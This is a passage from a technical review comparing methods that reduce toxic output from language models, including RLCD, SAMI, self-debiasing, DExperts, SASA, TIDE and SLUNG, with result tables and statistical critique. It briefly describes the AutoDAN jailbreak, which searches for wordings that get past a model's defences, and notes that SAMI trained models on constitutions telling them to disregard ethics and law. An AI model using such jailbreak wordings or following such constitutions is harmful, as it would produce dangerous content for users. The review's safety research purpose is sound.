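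The other ablations have the same problem of small numbers. Removing the exemption for shared openings lowered harmlessness from 98.3% to 96.6%, probably a difference of one question out of 58, and lowered helpfulness by two questions. Varying the weight from 0.1 to 1 changed harmlessness by at most two questions. The amount of training data had a clearer effect. Harmlessness rose from 86% with 2,000 examples to 98% with 16,000.

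AutoDAN is an attack that searches for wordings of a harmful request that get past a model's defences. PT-ALIGN cut the attack's success rate over 400 requests from 29.4% to 0.5%, compared with 5.1% for Meta's own chat version of the model. None of these tests measures toxicity itself. A polite explanation of how to commit fraud counts as harmful here, but Perspective API would probably give it a low toxicity score.

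Xu, Nan and colleagues report that humans contributed fewer than 50 annotations. But Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, with its safety settings adjusted, wrote the ten sample instructions and six sample answers that showed the model what to do, which counts as help from a second model (rung 4).

Toxic text that a model writes may also be too uniform. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compared abuse written by people with abuse from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and found that people use a wider variety of insults than the models, which tend to repeat themselves. Penalising abuse that the model wrote itself might therefore miss much of the abuse that people write.

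### Assuming that the harmless prompt gives the better answer

An earlier method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (*RLCD*; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), also relied on the prompt in place of a label. It starts from just over 40,000 conversations, many of them offensive. A language model writes the next reply twice, once introduced by a phrase such as "(harmless response)" and once by a phrase such as "(harmful response)". The 16 pairs of phrases are kept as similar as possible so that the replies differ in little besides harmfulness.

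RLCD marks the reply to the harmless prompt as the better one without checking its content. A preference model then learns to give the reply marked better in each pair a higher score. PPO uses that score as its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. People supply the provoking conversations and, as in self-debiasing, a description of the behaviour.

The obvious alternative is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which generates two replies to the same prompt and has the model judge which is less harmful. Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with RLAIF and with plain fine-tuning on the harmless replies. They trained LLaMA-7B in every case, using replies generated by either LLaMA-7B itself or the larger LLaMA-30B. People compared 200 pairs of outputs for harmlessness, with the two scores in each pair adding up to 9, and GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs.

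| RLCD compared with | Writer of the training replies | Human scores (RLCD, other) | GPT-4 preferred RLCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated LLaMA-7B | 7B | 5.44, 3.56 | 82.8 |
| RLAIF | 7B | 5.62, 3.38 | 84.8 |
| Harmless replies only | 7B | 4.51, 4.49 | 69.7 |
| RLAIF | 30B | 4.71, 4.29 | 60.3 |
| Harmless replies only | 30B | 4.80, 4.20 | 64.5 |

RLCD clearly beat the untreated model. But when the 7B model wrote the replies, people rated RLCD no more harmless than a model trained only on the harmless replies. GPT-4 did rate RLCD more harmless, and so did people, by a smaller margin, when the 30B model wrote the replies. So the evidence that the harmful replies help is mixed, as it is for PT-ALIGN.

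RLCD's central assumption, that the "harmless" reply in each pair is the less harmful one, is also weakly supported. Yang and colleagues checked the labels with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. Its scores matched the labels in only 54% of the pairs from the 7B model and 60% of those from the 30B model. RLAIF's labels matched in 44% and 46% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

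Their own theoretical model shows how weak the prompts must have been. Suppose the harmlessness of replies follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmless prompt raises the average by Δ compared with the harmful one. The share of correct labels is then

$$\Phi\big(\Delta/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A Δ of 3 would make 98% of the labels correct. The measured 54% corresponds to a Δ of only 0.14, and 60% to 0.36. The reward model makes mistakes too, so the true figures may be higher. Training can still work with labels this noisy if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out over 40,000 pairs.

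Another experiment kept RLCD's paired replies but had the model relabel them by its own judgement. GPT-4 preferred the results from the original labels 86% of the time with the 7B model and 55% of the time with the 30B model. The smaller model was evidently better at writing two different replies than at telling them apart.

Optimising for harmlessness can also make a model evasive. When the prompts mentioned harmlessness and related qualities but not helpfulness, the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. Even in the main 7B experiment, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 74% to 43%, partly because the model kept refusing in the same words.

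### Mutual information between principles and answers

SAMI, the method in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024), trains a model to follow written principles, called a constitution, without marking one answer as better than another. For dialogue, the researchers used four constitutions, covering every combination of helpful or unhelpful with harmless or not harmless. Claude 3 Opus wrote the constitutions, and the researchers shortened them by hand.

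The goal is to increase the mutual information between constitutions and answers, which measures how much an answer reveals about the constitution behind it. Nobody can compute this directly for a language model, because it would require summing over every possible answer. SAMI therefore raises a lower bound from the InfoNCE family. Take a query x and K constitutions c₁ to c_K, and let the model π write one answer under each, y₁ to y_K. The bound is the expected value of

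$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}$$

The numerator is the probability of an answer under its own constitution, and the denominator is its average probability under all of them. If the model ignores the constitutions, these probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Suppose there are two constitutions, and an answer has a probability of 0.03 under its own and 0.01 under the other. The average is 0.02, the ratio is 1.5 and the logarithm is 0.41. If the answer were impossible under the other constitution, the ratio would be 2 and the logarithm 0.69, the maximum for two constitutions.

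SAMI averages this with a second term that holds the constitution fixed and compares the answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer y was written under constitution c_j is proportional to π(y | x, c_j) divided by the overall probability of y. Fränken and colleagues assume that this overall probability is the same for every sampled answer, so it cancels out. This assumption is almost certainly not exactly true when answers differ in length. The trained models did write longer answers in dialogue, and the researchers corrected their results for length.

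Exchanging the harmless constitutions for the harmful ones would leave SAMI's bound unchanged, just as exchanging toxic and neutral sentences leaves SimCSE's loss unchanged. Two of the four constitutions contained instructions to disregard ethics and the law, and training rewarded the model for following those too. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help models follow harmful principles. SAMI makes a model easier to steer rather than less toxic, because the preference for harmless output comes only from the constitution someone puts in the prompt.

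The final version of Mistral-7B needed only six gradient steps on 768 queries. On 250 queries from a harmlessness dataset, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the original model 77% of the time, and to those of Mistral's own instruction-trained version 57% of the time. Training for longer without some constraint can make the model produce gibberish.

The evaluation did not measure toxicity, and "harmlessness" only loosely describes what GPT-4 judged. GPT-4 chose which answer better matched a constitution that also asked for detailed, insightful help. For example, when a user asked for pranks with a pen, the original model refused, while the trained model suggested doodles and a secret message folded into origami. The trained model's answer was better, but the original model's refusal was not toxic.

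The experiments include no model fine-tuned only on answers written under the harmless constitution, so they don't show how much the contrast contributes. It made little difference which model wrote the principles. On a summarising task, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B beat the original 71% of the time with principles from a small model and 70% with principles from Claude. A follow-up, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), found that SAMI followed principles better than DPO in 57.5% of comparisons. The researchers first had Llama-3.1-8B write its own training data, but switched to data from its stronger instruction-trained version.

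### Can a model correct what it does not recognise?

If a model mistakes a stereotype for a neutral remark, SRD leaves the remark unchanged and produces no training pair. In RLCD, the same model might give that stereotype as its "harmless" reply, and training would then reinforce it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SRD depends on a model's ability to detect toxicity, and that weaker models may not benefit.

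Their low error rates on ToxiGen may reflect an easy test. Some of the published examples combine two or three statements of the same kind, which makes them easier to judge than a single sentence. On ImplicitHate, a set of tweets with human labels for mostly implied hate, SRD training reduced Llama-3.2-3B's error rate from 24% to 16%. But a second measure, which on ToxiGen equals the average of the accuracies on toxic and on harmless text, rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. If it means the same here, the model must have got worse at judging one of the two kinds of tweet while improving on the other.

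A model can also overlook an error in its own answer that it would recognise in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the mistake was in the model's own answer. The tasks were arithmetic and logic, so the figure may not apply to insults. SRD probably avoids much of this problem because it shows the model its output in a fresh prompt, as a text to examine, which doesn't happen when a chatbot has to correct itself mid-sentence.

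Larger models were better at recognising toxic text in the self-diagnosis tests by Schick and colleagues. RLCD's relabelling experiment found a similar pattern, with the model's own judgement nearly useless at 7 billion parameters and almost good enough at 30 billion. But size was not enough when Yang and colleagues used RLAIF. The preference model trained on the 30B model's judgements agreed with people on harmlessness only 46% of the time, and rose above chance, to 57%, only after they added worked examples to the prompt. They suspect that small models asked for the "less harmful" reply sometimes react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one.

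Instruction training seems to matter at least as much as size. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B called 53% of harmless texts toxic, while the instruction-trained version of the same size did so for 1%. Llama-3.2-3B wrongly flagged 5%, compared with 46% for the older and larger Llama-2-7B chat model. Instruction training usually draws on human ratings, so a model that judges toxicity well may have learned to do so from labels.

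A model's ability to recognise toxicity also doesn't determine whether it will reduce or increase it. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) told a 7-billion-parameter model over successive rounds to make its text less toxic, without changing its weights. Toxicity fell, then levelled off within six rounds on average. When they inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the model's internal state immediately moved towards toxicity, despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds.

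## Direct comparisons with labelled detoxification

SRD, RLCD and similar methods save developers the cost of labelling text. Their value depends partly on how much more toxicity a labelled method would remove. Several studies compared the two kinds of method on the same prompts, mostly using versions of GPT-2.

### GPT-2 Large with ordinary sampling

Leong and colleagues compared toxification reversal and self-debiasing with the labelled methods DAPT, GeDi, DExperts and attribute conditioning (ATCON). ATCON fine-tunes a model on text marked "toxic" or "non-toxic", then places the non-toxic marker before each prompt. The comparison used 7,785 non-toxic and 2,122 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

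| Method | Labelled? | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts (%) | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | | 38.2 | 11.3 | 84.2 | 11.9 |
| Self-debiasing, decay constant 100 | no | 20.3 | 21.1 | 65.5 | 23.3 |
| Toxification reversal | no | 17.5 | 13.1 | 62.5 | 13.8 |
| DAPT | yes | 18.9 | 19.7 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| DExperts | yes | 10.0 | 12.6 | 42.2 | 13.6 |
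| GeDi | yes | 24.8 | 38.2 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| ATCON | yes | 42.0 | 63.0 | 85.1 | 69.5 |

DExperts reduced toxicity more than toxification reversal on both sets of prompts, with slightly lower perplexity. Among the other labelled methods, DAPT was slightly more toxic than toxification reversal on non-toxic prompts, GeDi was clearly more toxic, and both were less fluent. ATCON made the model slightly more toxic and far less fluent. In a separate test, Leong and colleagues used BART-detox, a model trained on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences, to rewrite GPT-2 Large's finished output. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only to 34.1%, and perplexity almost tripled.

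Labels helped more on toxic prompts than on non-toxic ones. Toxification reversal achieved 73% of DExperts' toxicity reduction on non-toxic prompts but only 52% on toxic ones. It was also slightly ahead of DAPT and ahead of GeDi on non-toxic prompts, but fell 5.5 points behind DAPT and 28 points behind GeDi on toxic ones.

Some of this widening is due to the measure, which counts a prompt as a failure if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. On toxic prompts, a method can therefore make many continuations non-toxic and barely improve its score. We can roughly convert the percentages into the chance that a single continuation is toxic by assuming that all prompts in a set are equally likely to provoke toxicity. Toxification reversal then achieves 77% of DExperts' reduction on non-toxic prompts and 66% on toxic ones, so the gap still widens, but less.

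The rest may come from how toxification reversal finds its direction. The method compares the prompt after a toxic prefix with the same prompt after a polite one, so if the prompt is an insult, its influence largely cancels out and the method subtracts only what the prefixes add. In DExperts, the expert and anti-expert would probably continue an insult quite differently.

DExperts needs three models in memory, with 2.3 billion parameters in total instead of 774 million, but it was only about 14% slower than toxification reversal, at 943 milliseconds per sample compared with 828.

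Tuning probably favoured toxification reversal, because Leong and colleagues tried several strengths for their own method but used the weights for DExperts and GeDi as released. The scoring may have favoured the labelled methods, since they suspect that DExperts and GeDi had learned some of the same patterns as the classifier. Leong and colleagues also asked three graduate students to compare 50 pairs of outputs from toxification reversal and DExperts. The students judged toxification reversal less toxic 18.8% of the time and more toxic 9.4% of the time, and called the rest ties.

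### GPT-2 Large at low temperature

When Saglam and Kalogerias reran these methods at a temperature of 0.1, toxification reversal beat DExperts. They used the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, as well as AttaQ, a set of questions meant to draw out harmful answers, and BOLD, a set of sentence openings that are mostly harmless. They also tested RAD (reward-augmented decoding), a labelled method favouring candidate words that a separately trained reward model scores well.

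The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of three continuations was toxic, with perplexity in brackets.

| Method | Challenging prompts | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9 (4.1) | 7.2 (3.4) | 1.4 (4.8) |
| Toxification reversal | 32.1 (6.6) | 2.8 (4.7) | 0.2 (7.6) |
| DExperts | 56.2 (4.2) | 5.7 (3.4) | 0.8 (4.9) |
| GeDi | 25.0 (7.5) | 4.5 (3.5) | 0.6 (4.9) |
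| RAD, strength 50 | 12.0 (5.5) | 1.5 (3.5) | 0.1 (4.8) |

It is unclear why DExperts reduced toxicity so little here. Saglam and Kalogerias ran it with default settings, which may be too weak when the model nearly always picks its most likely word. So the ranking of toxification reversal and DExperts depends on how the model samples. But RAD beat toxification reversal on all three sets, with lower perplexity each time.

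The perplexity figures also suggest that labels help a method intervene only when needed. GeDi raised perplexity by 81% on the challenging prompts but by only 2% on BOLD, where there was almost nothing to correct. RAD raised it by 33% and less than 1%, respectively. Toxification reversal raised it by about 60% on both. It subtracts a toxic direction at every word, whether or not the text is becoming toxic, so its output is less fluent even on harmless prompts.

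### Self-debiasing against DAPT and a word filter

Schick and colleagues compared self-debiasing with DAPT and with a filter that stops the model from writing any of 403 words. They used GPT-2 XL and the challenging prompts. The first three columns give the percentage of continuations that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more.

| Version | Average, six attributes | Toxicity | Threats | Perplexity |
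|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39.4 | 61.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, decay constant 10 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, decay constant 100 | 17.6 | 29.5 | 6.7 | 21.4 |
| Word filter | 27.2 | 44.5 | 15.4 | not reported |
| Word filter and self-debiasing (10) | 22.2 | 36.5 | 11.7 | not reported |
| DAPT | 32.8 | 51.5 | 12.7 | 18.8 |
| DAPT and self-debiasing (10) | 25.0 | 40.8 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

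The word filter was slightly better than self-debiasing at its weakest setting and much worse than self-debiasing at its strongest. The filter hardly reduced threats, probably because a sentence like "You will regret this" contains no word that anyone would ban.

DAPT was a weak baseline in this test, so the win over it is weak evidence of how self-debiasing compares with DAPT at its best. Schick and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 clean documents for three passes in batches of 512. If each document counts as one example, that is only about 59 updates. Leong and colleagues compared the methods on the smaller GPT-2 Large, using a version of DAPT that Liu and colleagues had trained. That version produced less toxic and slightly more fluent text than the strongest self-debiasing, with lower toxicity on both sets of prompts.

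Adding weak self-debiasing to DAPT lowered the average from 32.8% to 25.0% and left perplexity almost unchanged. A developer who already has labelled data may therefore still gain from a method that doesn't need it.

### Self-detoxification against PPLM

Xu and colleagues report a larger advantage over PPLM for self-detoxification. On toxic prompts, PPLM lowered GPT-2 Large's average toxicity only from 0.49 to 0.46, while self-detoxification lowered it to 0.26. On creative-writing prompts, average toxicity was 0.19 with PPLM and 0.14 with self-detoxification. PPLM also took 0.33 seconds per token, more than five times as long as self-detoxification.

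The gap of 0.05 on creative-writing prompts is the fairer measure, because self-detoxification's toxic model had trained on continuations of the toxic prompts.

PPLM also did suspiciously badly. On toxic prompts, it scored 19 for word variety, against 62 for the untreated model, so its output must have been very repetitive. It had done much better in its developers' own tests, which included ten nonsense strings designed to trigger racist text. With these strings as prompts, PPLM cut the number of toxic passages from 318 out of 500 to 23. Xu and colleagues ran self-detoxification on the same strings and also got 23.

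They counted 6 toxic passages out of 150 generated from plain openings about three ethnic groups, compared with 10 for PPLM and 15 for untreated GPT-2. The difference between 6 and 10 could easily be chance. They took the PPLM and GPT-2 figures from the earlier paper, so any difference in how the two research teams judged passages would also affect the comparison. Together, these tests suggest that self-detoxification can match PPLM, but they are poor evidence that it is much better.

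### Contrastive perplexity against preference training

In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Klein and Nabi compare their method with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but uses the average log probability per token and needs no frozen copy of the original model. All runs started from Mistral-7B, and the PPO reward came from a hate speech classifier. The last row of the table comes from an ablation with just one plain and one toxic version of each sentence.

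| Training | Toxic outputs (%) | Similarity to input | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 ± 0.5 | 0.48 | |
| SimPO | 28.3 ± 2.9 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| PPO | 13.9 ± 3.7 | 0.35 | 4 |
| DPO | 7.4 ± 3.0 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| Contrastive perplexity | 4.3 ± 1.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Contrastive perplexity, one version each | 17.2 ± 6.8 | 0.50 | not reported |

Contrastive perplexity's lead over DPO is uncertain. Its range of 3.3% to 5.3% overlaps with DPO's range of 4.3% to 10.4%. Klein and Nabi repeated their own training five times. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs for both methods, the difference gives a t statistic of about 2.1, below the value of about 2.6 needed for significance at the 5% level with so few runs.

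In the ablation, when contrastive perplexity had only one text on each side, as DPO does, 17.2% of outputs were toxic, more than twice DPO's rate. Its advantage may therefore come from using several versions of each sentence at once rather than from a better way to compare two texts.

SimPO's result is hard to trust because the method barely improved on the untreated model. Klein and Nabi describe a search over settings for their own method but not for the others, so SimPO may have had bad settings, and PPO could have too.

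The comparison is also probably not one between labelled and unlabelled training, because contrastive perplexity starts from human-rated sentences. Klein and Nabi do not say which pairs they used for DPO and SimPO. If they used the same rewrites by Vicuna, all three methods had the same information about toxicity, and the table compares loss functions. If they used other data, contrastive perplexity had the advantage of training on sentences much like those in the test.

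The same test included GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial chatbot that OpenAI had already trained to avoid harmful output. Only 3.4% of its outputs were toxic, and their similarity to the input was 0.53, so it was slightly less toxic than contrastive perplexity and stayed closer to the subject. It is a different and probably much larger model, so the result is better evidence of what developers can achieve with extensive safety training than of how well any particular method works.

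### SASA: a "self-detoxifier" that uses labels

*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling). Like toxification reversal, SASA uses only the model's own internal vectors and leaves the weights unchanged. But it finds the toxic direction from a dataset of texts labelled for toxicity, which puts it on the top rung of the ladder when those labels come from people.

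SASA passes each labelled text through the model and records the vector g at the last token. It then computes the average vector μ₁ of the non-toxic texts, the average vector μ₂ of the toxic ones, and a matrix Σ that describes how vectors vary around their averages. These determine a flat boundary between the two groups. The margin of a new text is its distance from the boundary:

$$m=\frac{w^{\top}(g-b)}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}$$

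Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the non-toxic average is (1, 3), the toxic average is (3, 1), and Σ is the identity matrix, which has no effect. Then w is (−1, 1) and b is (2, 2). A text at (2, 3) has a margin of 0.71 and falls on the non-toxic side, while a text at (3, 2) has a margin of −0.71 and falls on the toxic side. Exchanging the labels would reverse both signs, so the labels determine which side counts as non-toxic.

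To choose the next word, SASA computes the margin that the text would have after each candidate c. It turns these margins into values π(c) that add up to one, and adds them to the model's raw scores z(c):

$$p(c)\propto e^{\,z(c)+\beta\,\pi(c)}$$

Ko and colleagues prove that this is the best possible trade-off between a high average π and a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities, with β setting the balance. In their own tests, SASA beat RAD on the challenging prompts, with a toxicity of 0.43 against 0.48 at about the same perplexity. On AttaQ, its toxicity was 0.14 against RAD's 0.26, with lower perplexity.

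Saglam and Kalogerias could not reproduce this advantage. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-2 Large produced toxic text on 62.1% of the challenging prompts with SASA at a strength of 100, compared with 63.9% without it. They explain that the model's probabilities are then so concentrated on a few words that SASA's adjustment hardly changes them. A temperature of 0.1 turns a 2-point lead in raw score into a 20-point lead. If the adjustment is applied after that step, it has to overcome all 20 points, and each π(c) is small when there are many candidates.

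SASA worked better at a temperature of 1. With 25 continuations per prompt, it lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 99.1% to 44.3%, but RAD at the same strength reached 22.6% with lower perplexity. An unlabelled method would therefore have to perform very badly not to beat SASA at low temperature, and beating it there doesn't show that the method beats the best labelled ones.

### Following a toxicity score downhill

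Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE (test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings), adjusts the embeddings of the prompt rather than the model or its word probabilities. These embeddings are the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens when they enter the model. Perspective API scores a continuation for toxicity, and TIDE searches for a small change to the embeddings that would lower the score.

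Since nobody outside Jigsaw can compute the gradient of that score, TIDE estimates it by trial and error. With X for the embeddings, Φ(X) for the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, and U₁ to U_N for random noise, the estimate is

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

where μ sets the size of the noise. Imagine that X is a single number and the current score is 0.80. Raising X by 0.1 gives a score of 0.74, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.85. The two terms are −0.6 and −0.5, so g is −0.55. TIDE moves against the gradient and therefore raises X. It repeats this until the score drops below 0.5, with a limit on how far the embeddings can move from the original prompt.

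The phrase "without Training or Learning Anything" in the paper's title is true of the language model but not of Perspective API, the classifier TIDE depends on. Because that classifier was trained on human labels, TIDE belongs on rung 5. On the challenging prompts, GPT-2 Large needed an average of 3.17 rounds of nine continuations each, so the classifier had to score about 29 continuations per prompt. This took 4.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 for RAD.

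TIDE reduced the share of challenging prompts with a toxic continuation to 0.3%. A low figure is almost guaranteed, because TIDE stops when Perspective API's score falls below 0.5 and the evaluation counts a continuation as toxic when the same classifier scores it above 0.5. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the GPT-2 outputs with Detoxify, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 0.114 and RAD's was 0.121, at similar perplexity. The comparison does not include the simpler method of generating 29 ordinary continuations and keeping the one the classifier rates least toxic, so it is unclear how much TIDE's search through embeddings adds.

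### Learning from toxic text without learning to write it

The usual way to use toxicity labels in pretraining is to remove toxic documents, but a model that has never seen abuse is worse at recognising it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, try to avoid this with a method called SLUNG (selective loss to understand but not generate). A classifier flags toxic sentences, and the training loss treats their tokens differently:

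$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{safe}}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\;-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flagged}}f(x_i)$$

In the masked version, f is zero, so the model is not trained to produce the flagged tokens. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − p), which makes those tokens less likely. In both versions, the model still conditions on the flagged text when predicting later tokens. If a document contains "You are a worthless idiot. He apologised the next morning", the model learns that an apology may follow an insult without learning to produce the insult.

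Wang and colleagues repeated the last 4 billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, a small open model, and mixed in about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that its developers' toxicity filter had rejected. They then measured the toxicity of the model's output on 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and tested how well a simple classifier could recognise toxic comments from the model's internal vectors.

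Ordinary training on the Reddit documents produced the most toxic model. Both versions of SLUNG were less toxic than that model and better at recognising toxicity. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement seems to depend on the toxic text. The original OLMo, which had not seen the extra documents, was the least toxic. SLUNG therefore limits the harm from toxic training text but does not detoxify an existing model.

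The unlikelihood version predicted harmless Reddit text less well, with a perplexity of 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked version and 17.2 for training on the harmless sentences alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlikelihood training discourages the general style of Reddit as well as the abuse.

The OPT report suggested a link between detecting abuse and writing it. SLUNG weakens that link, so a model trained with it might be both safer to begin with and easier to steer by description. Wang and colleagues did not test any unlabelled method on their models.

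### Results on newer models

Saglam and Kalogerias also tested three newer models on the challenging prompts, but only with methods that use labels or a toxicity scorer. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a toxic continuation at a temperature of 0.1. Perplexity is in brackets and is comparable only within a row, because each family of models has its own scoring model.

| Model | Untreated | RAD, strength 75 | SASA, strength 100 | TIDE |
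|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7 (3.5) | 9.8 (5.2) | 62.9 (3.6) | 6.0 (5.2) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 58.8 (3.4) | 8.5 (5.0) | 56.1 (3.5) | 0.2 (4.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5 (4.3) | 6.7 (5.3) | 28.9 (4.3) | 0.3 (4.2) |

RAD's results are a reasonable target for an unlabelled method on such models. It brought the rate below 10% in all three, while perplexity rose by a quarter to a half. Toxification reversal fell far short of that on GPT-2 Large. Newer models may have learned more about toxicity, which could help a method that steers by description, but the improvement would have to be large to match RAD.

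Zhang and colleagues' test on Llama-3.2-3B is more encouraging for unlabelled methods, since SRD reduced toxic output slightly more than CMD did. But CMD was designed for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and this test used ToxiGen statements.

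## Evidence from inside the models

Self-debiasing, toxification reversal and SRD all assume that a pretrained model already represents toxic text differently from other text. Researchers can test this by training a probe on the model's internal vectors. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained one on GPT-2 medium using most of about 560,000 labelled Jigsaw comments, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained probes on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and each was over 91% accurate.

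Accuracy alone can be misleading, because if nine comments in ten are harmless, a probe that labels everything harmless scores 90%. The direction the probe learned is better evidence. The words closest to it in GPT-2's vocabulary are obscenities. When Lee and colleagues subtracted it from the last layer during generation, average toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.45 to 0.25, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.6.

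GPT-2 medium has an internal direction for toxicity, or at least for swearing, but finding it required labels. A probe trained on labels can pick out a faint direction, whereas the unsupervised methods that Farquhar and colleagues tested found whichever feature was most prominent. The probe results therefore support methods that name toxicity in a prompt more than methods meant to discover it in raw text.

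### Why a plot can hide the separation

*Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* includes a plot that seems to contradict the probes. Klein and Nabi plotted sentence vectors from Mistral-7B using t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Toxic and neutral sentences were mixed together before Klein and Nabi trained the model and formed separate clusters afterwards.

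Yet the probe of Yang and colleagues did well on Mistral-7B, among other models. The texts were different, but both results could hold even for the same text, because a sentence vector also reflects subject, length and style. If subject affects the vector most, an insult about Muslims will appear near a neutral sentence about Muslims, even when one direction among thousands separates the two. t-SNE can also exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so the "after" picture is weak evidence too.

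The plot has no accompanying numerical measure of separation, such as a probe's accuracy before and after training. The perplexities in the same paper are firmer evidence that training changed the model. Average perplexity rose from 5.04 to 7.94 on toxic text, but only from 3.03 to 3.59 on neutral text. These increases reflect what the model learned from the contrast and don't show what the model had already learned.

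*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a t-SNE plot for a single attention head in Llama-3-8B, in which toxic and non-toxic text were partly separate before any training. This may be because the researchers chose a head that was sensitive to toxicity.

### Adding toxic text to pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model represents toxicity more clearly when it has read more of it. Their starting point is that a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so features have to share directions. They define the entanglement of feature i as

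$$E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose the directions for toxicity and religion are 60 degrees apart. The entanglement of toxicity is then at least 0.5, and moving a vector one unit away from toxicity also moves it half a unit away from religion.

In a toy network with four-dimensional vectors, trained on 12 features, the features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. Adding data on the rare features brought their entanglement down towards the average.

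For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B from scratch on C4, a filtered collection of web text, mixed with posts from the forum 4chan. They varied the share of 4chan data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

The researchers measured separability by training a probe on every attention head, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts with human ratings. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The number of highly accurate heads also grew, which matters more for steering because steering uses only the best heads. They ran this comparison only at 0% and 25%, so it does not show how separability changed in between. The models did get steadily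 better at saying whether a text was toxic as the share of 4chan data rose, while their accuracy on MMLU stayed between 31% and 33%.

They then tried to detoxify the models. One treatment was a plain instruction to keep all output respectful and free from toxic content. Another was inference-time intervention, which shifts outputs in the non-toxic direction at the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. The table gives average Perspective API toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

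| Treatment | Clean model: ToxiGen | RTP | Loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | RTP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
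| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic.

The instruction is the only treatment in the table that needs no labels or training examples, so it is the closest to the unlabelled methods. On RealToxicityPrompts, it barely reduced the clean model's toxicity but cut the other model's by nearly half without increasing its loss. Li and colleagues did not test self-debiasing or toxification reversal, which depend on the same kind of knowledge.

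The 4chan model's advantage under steering is less consistent. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

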